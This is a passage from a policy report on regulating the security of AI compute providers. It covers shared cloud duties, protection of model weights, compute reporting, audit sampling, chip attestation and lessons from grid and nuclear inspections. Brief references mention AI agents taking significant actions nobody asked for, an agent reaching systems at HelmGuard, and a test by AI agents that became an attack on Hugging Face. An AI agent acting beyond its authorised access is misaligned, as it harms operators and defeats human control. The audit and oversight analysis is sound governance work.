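| Buildings, power and chips | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Barriers between customers | Provider | Provider | Provider and developer |
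| Operating system and chip software | Customer | Provider | Provider or developer |
| Access to the model weights | Customer | Both | Developer |
| Staff logins and permissions | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Use of the answers | Customer | Customer | Customer |

The Nvidia container flaw of 2025 shows why these duties matter. Companies that rented whole machines and managed the software themselves had to install the repair, but customers whose provider ran the containers could only ask the provider to install it.

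Customers cause many breaches themselves. In the 2019 Capital One theft, the intruder entered through a firewall that the bank had misconfigured, and AWS's systems worked as designed. But providers can make such mistakes less damaging, and AWS later introduced a safer version of the service the intruder had exploited. A sensible law could require providers to make secure settings the default and include security logs in the basic price, while leaving customers responsible for deciding who gets access.

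The split also means that a duty to protect weights can't fall on developers alone. A developer that rents its computers can limit how many employees have access, but only the provider can guard the building, vet the technicians who work there and install protective hardware. Confidential computing, a promising technique, keeps data encrypted until it is inside a protected part of the chip, so even the provider's administrators can't read it. A regulator that requires SL4 of a developer also has to require the matching measures of its cloud provider, which may not be a designated firm.

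### Compute providers as intermediaries

*Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, proposes that governments use compute providers to help supervise their customers. Providers would have four roles:

- As securers, they would protect AI systems and the infrastructure that runs them.
- As record keepers, they would hold information about large customers for policymakers.
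- As verifiers, they would check what customers do, for instance whether a developer training a very large model had notified the government.
- As enforcers, they would act against customers who broke the rules, for example by cutting off their access.

Only the securing role resembles the duties that British and EU law already place on designated providers.

The authors argue that providers can do much of this with information they already hold. A customer that rents 20,000 H100 chips for 90 days uses 43.2 million chip-hours, about six times the roughly 7 million needed to reach the EU's threshold for a model with systemic risk. The provider can work this out from the bill. It can often tell training from ordinary use too, because chips in a training run exchange huge amounts of data with one another and send little to the outside world. A model in service exchanges data steadily with its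 users.

A provider using this method might mistakenly flag a weather agency, because a large climate simulation also keeps thousands of chips exchanging data. A developer could divide its work among several providers, each of which would see only part of the total, though splitting a single training run across distant sites makes it slower and harder. The biggest gap is that Google, Meta and SpaceX can train on machines they own. No outside provider would see that training, so an auditor or regulator would have to check these companies directly.

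Privacy is the main objection. Even records that contain no customer content reveal when a company is training a model and roughly how large the model is. A duty on Google to study its customers' workloads could give it a commercial advantage over Anthropic. Foreign customers may also move to a cloud that doesn't collect such records, for fear that an American provider will pass them to the US government. The paper calls balancing confidentiality against risk reduction a critical challenge.

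Narrower reporting would ease the problem. A law could require records only for jobs above a high threshold, and require the provider to withhold them from its own AI staff. Belfield suggests anonymised usage reports, and describes a technique in which an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, so it would still need another way to find out whether the work was lawful.

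The enforcement role gives providers the most power over others. A mistaken shutdown could stop a hospital's software, and a provider threatened with punishment would tend to cut customers off too readily. It would be safer for an official to give the order, with a quick route of appeal. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to the British bill that would let regulations empower ministers to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems inside them, in an AI emergency (ControlAI, *Alex Sobel's amendment*). The bill as introduced already lets ministers direct regulated firms when national security requires it and the direction is proportionate, but it was not written specifically for AI emergencies.

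The United States came closest to adopting the record-keeping role. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and required owners to report computing clusters above a threshold equivalent to about 100,000 H100 chips. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training powerful models that could aid cyberattacks. In September it proposed quarterly reports from developers and cluster owners. Biden left office before the department finished either rule, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day.

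The customer-identification proposal could return without a new law, because it also rested on an order that Trump signed in January 2021. More recent federal guidance deals with incidents instead. In October 2026, three agencies published ten voluntary practices for AI agents that take significant actions nobody asked for during training or testing, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin. The White House separately called on AI companies to disclose incidents immediately. Neither step gives officials a record of who is renting large amounts of compute.

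### Detailed rules and outcomes

Security rules can specify the measures a company must take, or set a result and leave the method to the company. The British bill leans towards the second approach and would require firms to take "appropriate and proportionate" steps, taking account of the state of the art. Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* describes it as less prescriptive than the EU's NIS2 Directive. NIS2 lists minimum measures, and the Commission has added technical requirements for cloud and data-centre companies.

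Detailed rules are easy to check and hard to dispute. A rule requiring companies to replace signing keys every year would have made Microsoft retire its 2016 key long before hackers used it, and an inspector could have confirmed compliance within minutes. Under a general duty to manage risk, Microsoft could have argued that avoiding another outage justified keeping the old key.

Detailed rules also go out of date. Many organisations used to make staff change their passwords every 90 days, until the US standards institute NIST advised against routine changes in 2017 because they led people to choose weaker passwords. Similarly, a rule that lists which employees may access a company's live systems might omit AI agents, whereas a rule limiting access to authorised users would have covered the agent at HelmGuard.

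The weakness of outcome-based rules is that outcomes are hard to observe. A company that has detected no theft may have excellent security or poor detection. The RAND levels partly solve this by specifying which attacker to stop and giving examples of suitable measures, which experts can revise without changing the goal. Small providers may also prefer a list of specific measures to a general standard, because they have fewer specialists to work out what "appropriate" requires.

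The bill combines the approaches by setting broad duties in the act and letting ministers add regulations and a code of practice. This allows faster changes but leaves companies unsure what they will have to do. A "critical supplier" named under the bill, for example, can't know its security duties until later regulations set them out. Detailed rules seem best suited to reporting deadlines, security logs and replacing cryptographic keys, where the right practice changes slowly. The best ways to protect model weights and keep customers separate from each other change with each generation of chips, so a fixed list of measures would probably be out of date before a regulator had inspected every provider.

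## How a mandatory security audit works

Auditors first decide what to examine and which standard to apply. They then gather evidence, visit sites, test machines, report their findings and return later to check whether the provider has fixed the problems. They can miss a weakness at any of these steps.

This example follows one audit of a hypothetical designated compute provider with 10,000 servers, each holding eight AI chips. The servers draw about 100 megawatts in total and are spread across three sites, one of them leased. The closest existing procedure is the EU's oversight of the 19 suppliers on its DORA list. The European Supervisory Authorities' *Guide on oversight activities* (2025) explains how these three EU agencies carry it out.

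### Scope, standard and evidence

The agencies assess each supplier's risks once a year and use the assessment to write an oversight plan for that supplier. They share the plan with the supplier, which can explain how the oversight might affect its customers outside finance. The oversight covers only the technology services that the supplier sells to financial firms.

Attackers ignore limits on an audit's scope. The key that hackers used against Microsoft's email customers in 2023 came from its consumer login system, so an audit confined to business email could have missed it. In the hypothetical audit, the provider might propose leaving out the leased site, or a login system that its other products share. The auditor should refuse to exclude either one if an intruder could use it to reach the servers under review.

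The standard has to be testable, such as a rule that the provider cancel a person's access within 24 hours of their leaving. Where the law sets only a broad duty, someone has to translate it into tests, and the audit is worth little if the provider does that alone. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for checking AI developers, that auditors should be free to set their own criteria instead of confirming those the company has chosen.

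The EU agencies can ask a supplier for evidence through a simple request, which carries no financial penalty for missing the deadline, or through a formal decision, which carries penalties for late or incomplete answers. During an investigation, their examiners can also copy records, summon the supplier's representatives and request telephone and data-traffic records.

The provider often chooses what the auditor sees. In December 2025, US prosecutors charged a former manager at a government contractor with concealing the true state of a cloud platform from assessors checking it for federal use. An auditor can reduce this risk by taking evidence directly from the systems that hold it. To check whether the provider cancels former employees' access, for example, she would take the list of former employees from the payroll system and compare it with the list of active accounts from the login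 system.

### Getting into the building

EU examiners may enter any business premises of the supplier, and may seal rooms and records while they work. They normally give reasonable notice but can skip it if a warning would defeat the purpose. They can inspect a site outside the EU, such as a Virginia data center that runs a European service, only if the supplier consents and the local authority doesn't object. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control over cloud providers could be limited even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries.

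Inspectors can also be deceived once they are on site. A 2026 US indictment alleges that three men linked to the server maker Supermicro conspired to smuggle AI chips to China, and that the scheme replaced the missing servers with non-working replicas bearing manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends that inspectors check the credentials of the company's representatives, look for tampered labels and confirm that the equipment works.

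An auditor can avoid travelling to a site by directing the provider's staff through the building over live video and giving them unpredictable instructions, such as to hold up a code. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as less effective than a visit, partly because AI can generate a false video feed in real time.

### What a sample can find

Four auditors can't inspect 10,000 servers by hand, so they check some at random. If a share p of the servers is misconfigured and the auditors check n of them, the chance that they find none is about

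(1 − p)ⁿ.

If 100 of a provider's 10,000 servers (1 percent) still accept a factory-set password, a random check of 60 servers will miss all of them about 55 percent of the time (0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55). If only 0.1 percent have the fault, the check will miss them all about 94 percent of the time.

| Misconfigured servers out of 10,000 | Chance that a sample of 60 finds none | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
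|---|---|---|
| 500 | about 5% | about 60 |
| 100 | 55% | about 300 |
| 10 | 94% | about 2,600 |
| 1 | 99.4% | 9,500 |

Auditors like samples of this size because a sample of 60 with no errors gives them about 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 5 percent (top row). That is useful for judging whether staff usually follow a procedure. But nearly 500 machines in this fleet could still be misconfigured, and an intruder may need only one. At 15 minutes a server, the 2,600 checks in the third row would take four people about a month.

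Auditors can do much better by sampling the machines where a fault would matter most. Suppose all ten misconfigured machines are among the 200 servers that control the rest. A random sample of 60 of those servers would miss all ten less than 3 percent of the time. Auditors can use their earlier mapping of the system to identify these servers.

### Checking the whole fleet

Software can compare every server's settings with an approved list every hour. This removes the need for sampling and most of the delay in finding errors. Under a yearly audit, a server misconfigured the day after the visit can stay that way for a year.

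The European Supervisory Authorities warn in *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks from frontier AI* (2026) that annual penetration tests and compliance audits may be insufficient, because attackers using AI can exploit a weakness soon after it emerges. As an example, they suggest that financial firms move towards continuous checks, but they do not require it. FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, has similarly been replacing some written evidence with automated checks since 2025.

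Brundage and colleagues would go further by having auditors state the assumptions behind each conclusion. A conclusion would lapse when any of its assumptions stopped being true. For the invented provider, that could mean a yearly review of how managers make security decisions, a review whenever the login system changes substantially, and hourly checks of server settings.

Automated checks have weaknesses too:

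- The software checks only the servers it knows about. A forgotten test machine that is missing from the inventory never appears in the results.
- It finds only what someone has written a rule for. Every server could pass while sharing an unknown flaw.
- An intruder who controls a server may be able to make it report the approved settings.
- Small error rates produce many false alarms. If the software compares 200 settings on each of 10,000 servers, it makes two million comparisons. If one in 10,000 is wrong, staff get 200 false alarms every hour and will soon start ignoring them.

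The auditing software can also make many providers fail at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A regulator that made every provider install the same auditing software, with deep access to every server, would create a similar risk and give attackers an attractive target. It would be safer for each provider to export a read-only copy of its settings for the auditor to analyse.

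The sample of 60 is still useful for testing the software. The auditors can pick 60 servers from the racks and check that each one is in the inventory and that its real settings match the reported ones. If the software is wrong about 5 percent of the fleet, they will probably find at least one error.

### Simulated attacks

Auditors also need a penetration test, because a settings check can't show whether a skilled intruder would find a way around the settings or whether anyone would notice. DORA requires certain important financial firms to undergo a demanding version called threat-led penetration testing, usually every three years. The testers study which attackers are likely to target the firm and imitate them against live systems for at least 12 weeks, while only a few of the firm's staff know. Attackers and defenders then review the operation together. Providers that support the firm's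 critical functions have to take part.

Even 12 weeks is short compared with the year-long operations that RAND's fourth security level assumes. The provider may also exclude some systems for fear of an outage, and a real attacker might target those.

The need to protect other customers' data also limits the testers, since a successful attack on a shared machine could expose it. Testers could instead rent two accounts on machines that hold nothing else and try to get from one to the other, but the provider might secure those machines more carefully than usual. The auditor could prevent this by choosing working servers at random and having the provider move its customers off them. She would record the settings before and after the move, then run the test. DORA also lets several financial firms share a test of a common provider, so the provider faces one controlled attack instead of dozens.

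Testers who use AI agents need firm technical limits on where the agents can go. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began as a test.

### Findings, repair and re-check

When an EU inspection ends, the examiners send the supplier their report so it can check the facts, and discuss the important findings at a closing meeting. They must issue recommendations within three months, after giving the supplier 30 days to comment on a draft and describe the likely effect on customers outside finance. The agencies link each recommendation to a finding and state the result they want, but can let the supplier choose the method.

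Repairs can be completed more than two years after an inspection ends. Suppose examiners finish inspecting the provider on 31 March 2027. Their recommendations are due by the end of June, and the provider then has 60 days to say whether it will follow them. If the repair period starts when those 60 days end, a simple fix that takes three to six months would be ready by the end of February 2028. The agencies allow up to two years for complex repairs, so those could last until August 2029. By then the provider may have replaced many of the chips the examiners inspected.

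Letting the provider correct errors protects it from mistakes in the audit, but also lets it bargain over wording. Findings can also reach the right people without leading to any change. After the 2019 data theft at Capital One, the US regulator of national banks found that the bank's internal auditors had missed many weaknesses in its cloud systems, and that the board had not acted effectively on some of the concerns they did raise.

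EU overseers follow up by reading the supplier's progress reports and supporting documents, and can open a new investigation where the risk is high. Reading reports takes little effort, but it means trusting evidence that the supplier produced. If the auditors of the invented provider found two control servers that accept an old kind of login, the provider could truthfully report that it had fixed both. In a proper re-check, auditors would test all 200 control servers and find out how the old login survived, since the same mistake may exist at the other two sites.

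### Certificates, examinations and attacks compared

| | Private certification | Supervisory examination | Simulated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the checkers | The provider | The regulator, or the firm with its approval | The provider, its customers or a regulator |
| Who sets the scope | Mostly the provider | The regulator, within its legal powers | The parties agree on targets |
| Who sees the result | Customers see a certificate or a confidential report | The regulator, and in some systems the provider's customers | The provider, the firm that ordered the test and sometimes a regulator |
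| Main strength | One result can serve thousands of customers | Legal power to demand evidence | Direct evidence of what an attacker can do |
| Main weakness | Checkers depend on the provider for income | Few examiners | Misses routes that nobody tries |

SOC 2 is an American type of report in which an accounting firm assesses a company's controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. Every SOC 2 report covers security, but the company chooses whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or the accuracy of processing. An ISO 27001 certificate lasts three years, with smaller checks each year, and the company can exclude controls if it justifies doing so. Under FedRAMP, the cloud company usually hires the accredited assessor, but government officials set the requirements and review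 the results.

The EU sets up a separate joint team to examine each supplier, according to EIOPA, the EU insurance agency. Each team includes staff from the three agencies and from the national regulators of the supplier's financial customers. The national authorities that supervise the supplier's cyber security can also join.

British regulators can order a skilled-person review, in which an outside expert answers the regulator's questions at the firm's expense. Regulators have long used these reviews to supervise banks, and Parliament extended them to critical third parties. The reviews give regulators access to specialists they could not employ full-time. Because the experts may hope to win other work from the same firm, the regulator has to approve them or appoint them directly.

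The United States has had a similar power since the Bank Service Company Act of 1962. Federal bank regulators can examine services that an outside company performs for a bank as if the bank performed them itself. Banks that use the company can usually get a copy of the examination report, so the American system is more open to customers than the European one.

In 2019, Federal Reserve examiners visited an Amazon cloud site in Virginia. The Wall Street Journal reported that they could read some documents only on Amazon's laptops and could not take anything away. Examiners working under those restrictions can't easily compare one visit with the next.

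For a compute provider, the three forms probably work best together. Certificates can cover routine controls, such as backup power and staff training. Examiners can then spend their time on systems that many customers share, and use simulated attacks to test the provider's claims.

### What EU and UK supervisors have done so far

The EU agencies merged their oversight teams in October 2024 and planned their first complete oversight cycle, including an initial round of examinations, for 2026, according to Legal 500's *The Joint Committee Of The ESAs Publish Their 2027 Priorities* (2026). In 2027 they plan to conduct more examinations, report on the 2026 work, and follow up on any recommendations from it. By the end of that year they will have completed two full years of oversight, according to Mondaq.

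In 2026 they also asked some suppliers how they identify and manage risks from frontier AI. They used the answers to set priorities for 2027 and have begun to add AI risks to their examination method.

The public can't yet judge whether any of this has made a supplier safer, because the recommendations are confidential. If a supplier rejects one for reasons that don't satisfy the agencies, the agencies must publish its name and the nature of the refusal, but a supplier that accepts a serious finding stays anonymous. The supplier's financial customers learn of the risk but don't get the recommendation. The European Central Bank has promised to tell banks about risks that the recommendations identify, according to Libnanews' *Banks*. It will also review how far banks depend on cloud providers and what they could do if one stopped.

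British supervision is at an earlier stage. The four cloud companies' interim self-assessments were due in mid-October 2026, and those of the five firms that the Treasury named in November should be due by about mid-February. How much assurance the self-assessments give will depend on how many of them the regulators check.

Five companies are subject to both the EU and British regimes, so cooperation could spare them duplicate requests. The EU agencies have assessed the British regulators' confidentiality rules as equivalent to their own, a step required before they can sign a cooperation agreement. The British regulators are the only foreign authorities on EIOPA's list of completed assessments.

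### Do certificates go with better security?

Several organisations have suffered serious breaches soon after passing a security check. The American retailer Target said assessors had certified it under the payment-card industry's security standard in September 2013. Two months later, hackers began stealing some 40 million card numbers from its tills. DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the certificates browsers use to recognise genuine websites, had also passed outside audits. After hackers issued hundreds of false certificates in its name in 2011, investigators found outdated software and weak passwords on its critical servers.

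Microsoft's Exchange Online had a FedRAMP authorisation when hackers read American officials' email in 2023. The Cyber Safety Review Board later recommended that FedRAMP be able to order special reviews after serious incidents.

These cases show that certified organisations can still be breached, but not how many breaches certification prevented. Comparisons between certified and uncertified organisations would be better evidence, but there are few. The British government reports that organisations with the controls in Cyber Essentials, its basic security scheme, make 92 percent fewer claims on their cyber insurance. Companies that seek a certificate probably take security more seriously to begin with, so some of the difference would exist without the scheme. The figure is also weak evidence about hyperscalers, because the scheme deals with basics such as software updates and access controls.

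The economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one, apparently because dubious sites had the most to gain from a badge that was easy to get. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission said that TRUSTe had skipped its promised yearly re-checks more than 1,000 times.

In March 2026 an anonymous critic who claimed to be a former customer accused Delve, a start-up that prepares companies for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits, of inventing records of tests and board meetings that never took place. Delve denied it and said that independent auditors issue the final reports. Whether or not the accusation is true, automating the collection of audit evidence can also make that evidence easier to fabricate.

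### Who pays, and who is qualified

Most certifiers work for the company they check, which can replace them the next year if they are strict. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment on this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then cut their pollution.

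A regulator could copy most of this for compute providers. Each provider would pay into a fund, the regulator would randomly assign the auditor, and a second team would repeat a few tests without warning. But judging a cloud's login system is harder than measuring smoke from a chimney, and a randomly assigned auditor has to learn each provider's systems from scratch.

Brundage and colleagues propose related safeguards, including disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between the industry and audit firms. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the Enron scandal. Such a body helps, but in 2024 that board's inspectors still found serious deficiencies in 39 percent of the company audits they reviewed,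 down from 46 percent the year before. The inspectors choose many audits that look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

Strict independence rules worsen the shortage of auditors. The people who best understand large chip clusters mostly work for the providers or their customers, and a long waiting period would keep them out when regulators need them most. In the EU, members of the joint teams stay on their home authority's payroll and may work on several suppliers at once, according to Springlex (2025). Consortia could fill some gaps by combining cloud engineers from one firm with auditors from another. Accreditation would also help, as long as the exams test skill and don't just add a fee.

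Sharing audits also makes good use of scarce auditors. DORA gives thousands of financial firms contractual rights to inspect their suppliers, and no provider could host them all. European banks and insurers have pooled inspectors in the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group since 2017. Auditors can protect other customers' confidentiality by reading sensitive records on site under a non-disclosure agreement, or by working with customer codes until a discrepancy justifies looking up a name.

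### Assurance levels for AI audits

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence a reader can place in their conclusions, whereas RAND's security levels grade how strong an attacker a company could stop. At AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1), the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems. At AAL-2, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and examine risks across the whole organisation. At AAL-4, the highest level, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

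A company can score low on security and high on assurance, or the reverse. An AAL-2 audit might show quite reliably that a developer's defences would stop only amateurs, while a claim to have reached RAND's third security level is less reliable if it rests on AAL-1 evidence. A regulator that requires a security level should therefore specify the assurance level too.

The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier developers generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally. No auditor could satisfy a law that required certainty against deception. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in the market for audits, although many of their proposals would constrain auditors.

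These audits focus on developers but would also cover how a developer allocates its computing power. If a developer rents its chips, an auditor could compare the developer's records with the provider's billing records, which the developer can't easily falsify. Both contracts would have to allow this.

### Asking the chips

Advanced AI chips each contain a unique cryptographic key. In hardware attestation, an auditor's computer sends a chip a random challenge, and the chip signs its reply with the key. A dummy server with a copied sticker can't produce a valid signature. The auditor of the invented provider could challenge all 80,000 chips in a single run instead of reading serial numbers in the racks. Some chips, including Nvidia's H100, can also sign a record of the firmware they run, which makes a compromised server harder to hide.

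The time a chip takes to reply is also evidence of where it is. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Frankfurt within 4 milliseconds, the signal had at most 2 milliseconds each way, so the chip is probably no more than 400 kilometres away. An auditor could use this to confirm that a bank's model or a developer's weights run only at inspected sites.

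Avellar and Grunewald point out that an operator can add delay to hide where a chip is, or use faster private links to make it seem closer than it is. An attacker who took over the timing servers could falsify the measurements. The method also can't locate chips that are in transit or switched off. They estimate that developing the firmware would cost less than $1 million and the timing servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is small compared with chip makers' profits. Nvidia is developing its own version. Checking chip locations doesn't detect an employee who has valid access and copies the weights, so auditors would still need to examine logins and outgoing traffic.

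### Auditing who received how much compute

Avellar and Grunewald also describe audits of the computing power that a cloud company supplies to each customer. They designed them to enforce possible limits on foreign cloud companies, but the audits would also suit the record keeping that *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes. For each customer, the provider calculates

compute = peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips.

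Suppose a customer rents 2,000 H100 chips for 60 days. At 10¹⁵ operations a second and 40 percent utilisation, that is about 4.1 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. If the customer rents the same amount from each of two other providers, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold, but no single provider's records look unusual. One proposal is therefore for cloud companies to share information about such customers, as banks do to detect fraud.

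Utilisation is the least certain number in the formula. If the provider doesn't measure it, an auditor has to assume a typical value or estimate it from the power the chips drew. At 60 percent utilisation instead of 40, a customer would have used 50 percent more compute.

An auditor can also check whether the records account for every chip. Over 90 days, the invented provider's 80,000 chips offer 172.8 million chip-hours. Suppose the provider billed customers for 130 million, used 25 million itself, and lost 10 million to repairs and idle time. That leaves 7.8 million chip-hours unexplained. Although that is only 4.5 percent of the total, it is enough to train a model above the EU's threshold. Since the provider compiles the logs, the auditor would want to compare them with records the provider doesn't control, such as the electricity company's meter readings.

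## What audits in electricity, nuclear, chemical and pipeline regulation have achieved

The best available evidence of what mandatory audits achieve comes from US security inspections of electricity, nuclear, chemical and pipeline companies. Inspectors keep finding faults that companies had missed, and companies usually fix them. Nobody has shown how many attacks this prevented. The chemical inspections stopped in 2023.

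| Industry | Who is covered | Who inspects, and how often | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Companies that run the high-voltage grid and the larger power stations | Six regional bodies, at least every three years for the main grid operators | Fines |
| Nuclear | Every licensed reactor, and two plants that handle highly enriched uranium | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, with regular inspections and a mock attack every three years | An order to shut down |
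| Chemicals, until July 2023 | About 3,200 sites with dangerous amounts of listed chemicals | CISA, about every 20 months on average | An order to stop operating |
| Pipelines | Roughly 100 operators that the government considers critical | The Transportation Security Administration; operators must also assess all their own measures over three years | Fines |

### Electricity

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the grid's security rules, called critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them and can enforce them itself. The first eight date from January 2008, and 1,492 American organisations now fall under the standards, according to PolicyRisk's summary of a FERC notice.

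At first each company decided which of its own assets were critical. When NERC surveyed the industry in 2009, only 31 percent of the companies that replied had identified even one. NERC's security chief asked them to look again, and NERC later replaced the companies' judgement with fixed criteria.

Companies now rate their computer systems as high, medium or low impact, and higher ratings bring more duties. The standards cover equipment whose loss or misuse would disturb the grid within 15 minutes, and companies must disregard any backup equipment when they judge this. High-impact systems include those in the control centres that coordinate large parts of the grid. Systems in a control centre that runs at least 1,500 megawatts of generation in one interconnected grid are rated medium or high.

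NERC's six regional bodies do most of the audits, and FERC has led several of its own each year since 2016. FERC's staff request documents, interview employees, watch demonstrations and inspect sites. They check some requirements by sampling.

FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) describes three problems from the latest round. One is that some companies left small local generators out of their totals when they rated a control centre. Auditors had seen operators running more than 500 such generators, with a combined capacity of about 1,700 megawatts. Losing any one of them would matter little to the grid, but an intruder in the control centre could switch them all off together.

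Contractors were the second problem. One company paid a contractor to keep its firewall rules up to date, but the contractor did not do the work and the company never checked. Another relied on a vendor to test its door-access system every two years, and the vendor missed the deadline. The standards hold the grid company responsible in both cases.

The third problem bears directly on AI infrastructure. Two companies had moved security functions to the cloud, one for door access and the other for staff logins, and neither could show that it met the standards. A grid company usually can't confirm background checks on a cloud provider's employees or record exactly which software the provider runs, and the provider is unlikely to let it test the system for weaknesses. Some vendors had claimed their cloud services complied with the standards when they met only part of them. FERC says the standards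 "simply do not contemplate" cloud services. NERC is writing new ones, and until they arrive FERC advises companies to keep high- and medium-impact systems out of the cloud.

Companies must fix any violation that they report or that auditors find, but NERC closes most minor cases without a penalty. The largest known CIP fine is $10 million, which NERC announced in January 2019 for 127 violations. NERC withheld the company's name, but the press identified it as Duke Energy.

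Violations are still common. RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* reports more than 800 violations of five CIP standards in 2025, compared with 89 of the most-violated operating standard. In the western region, companies' own reports of CIP violations rose by 50 percent in four years, according to the *Oversight Trends Update* (2026) from WECC, the regional body there. Late software updates and weak physical security were among the growing problems. WECC says the number depends on several things, including how well companies check themselves and when new versions of the standards take effect.

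FERC's own audits, by contrast, have led to fewer recommendations over time. The law firm Akin Gump counted 14 main recommendations in the report on the 2021 audits, and RTO Insider's *FERC Report Finds CIP Issues Declining* counted five in the next report. The 2025 report has three lessons. But FERC's overall finding has hardly changed, since its reports on the 2021, 2024 and 2025 audits all found that most of the companies' measures met the requirements. FERC audits so few companies that one careless operator could change the number of recommendations.

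In 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal programmes for Congress, found that FERC had approved the thresholds for the stricter duties without assessing whether attackers could do serious damage by hitting many smaller sites at once. Seven years later, in March 2026, FERC issued a final rule approving a standard with stronger controls for low-impact systems (Federal Register, 2026). Companies will then have further time to comply.

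### Nuclear power

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not have to choose which reactor operators to regulate, because nobody may run a reactor without its licence. Every plant must be able to defeat the kind of attack set out in a "design-basis threat", which describes the attackers, weapons and tactics the plant should expect. The NRC tests this with mock armed attacks.

The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* explains how the agency ran mock attacks on nuclear plants in 2025. Inspectors first tour the site, count the guards, study their positions and talk through attacks on a model of the plant. They then write scenarios aimed at the plant's weak points, with help from members of US special operations forces. A mock attack team tries to reach a "target set", the smallest group of equipment whose destruction would probably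 damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. Electronic equipment simulates the weapons, and a second guard force protects the real plant during the exercise.

The NRC ran 33 exercises at 18 sites in 2025. It rated 30 effective, one marginal (the attackers destroyed part of a target set) and two ineffective. The failure rate was 6 percent, compared with one failure in 23 exercises in 2014, as the trade magazine POWER reported. There were eight failures between 2018 and 2025, with no more than two in any year. These numbers are too small to show a trend, because two failures in 33 exercises are consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1 to 20 percent.

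In the 1990s, mock attacks revealed significant weaknesses at nearly half of the nuclear plants. The GAO reported in 2003 that these exercises had been fairly easy, because plants often brought in extra guards for them and the attackers had little relevant training. They took place about once every eight years, and in 2005 Congress made a three-year cycle compulsory. Plants seem to have got much better since the 1990s even though the tests became harder, which is probably the strongest sign in any of the four industries that inspection improved security. But the old and new failure rates use different definitions. The NRC also imposed tougher security requirements after the attacks of September 2001, so the exercises can't account for all of the improvement.

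The NRC grades its findings from green, the least serious, through white and yellow to red. A plant with a green finding only has to fix the fault. Higher grades bring further inspections and, in the worst cases, an order to shut down. Since 2018, every exercise in which a plant's defence against a mock attack was ineffective has led to a green finding. The NRC has reason to withhold the details, which could help an attacker, but outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the grades are right. Nuclear Engineering International reports that 90 of the country's 95 reactors were in the top performance category in the NRC's assessment for 2025.

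Inspectors at nuclear power plants find far more faults per inspection in cyber security than in other subjects. In 2025, they made 41 findings in 26 cyber security inspections, and 20 findings in 259 inspections of other subjects, such as guard training and drug testing. The NRC expects the number of cyber findings to fall as the plants' programmes mature. It began routine cyber inspections only in 2022, while plants have had decades to get used to inspections of their fences and guards.

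The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made 48 percent fewer security findings in 2025 than in 2024. The number of inspections fell by 10 percent, mainly because a government shutdown interrupted the work. The NRC attributes the drop in findings both to fewer problems in several areas, including cyber security, and to its own shift towards inspecting by risk. In June 2025 it told inspectors to check only the minimum number of items each procedure requires, unless a plant performs badly. The totals therefore don't show how much of the drop came from better security and how much from less checking.

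The NRC will soon inspect plant security even less. It is merging 11 security inspection procedures into four. After the 2026–2028 cycle, it plans to stop running mock attacks and instead observe one exercise run by the plant. This will save money and may make plants more willing to look for their own faults, but a plant that designs its own exercise has a reason to avoid testing its weakest points.

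### Chemical sites

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards programme began in 2007. A site that held more than a set quantity of any of about 300 listed chemicals had to report its holdings to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Officials estimated how much harm a theft or an attack could do, released most sites from further duties, and sorted the rest into four tiers, with the most dangerous in tier 1.

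Each site in a tier wrote a security plan to meet 18 performance standards, covering areas such as fences, theft, staff vetting and cyber security. The standards specified the results required, and each site chose how to achieve them. Inspectors visited before approving the plan and returned later to check that the site was following it. CISA, which later took over the programme, said it had been carrying out about 160 inspections a month before the lapse and had found at least one gap in more than a third of them.

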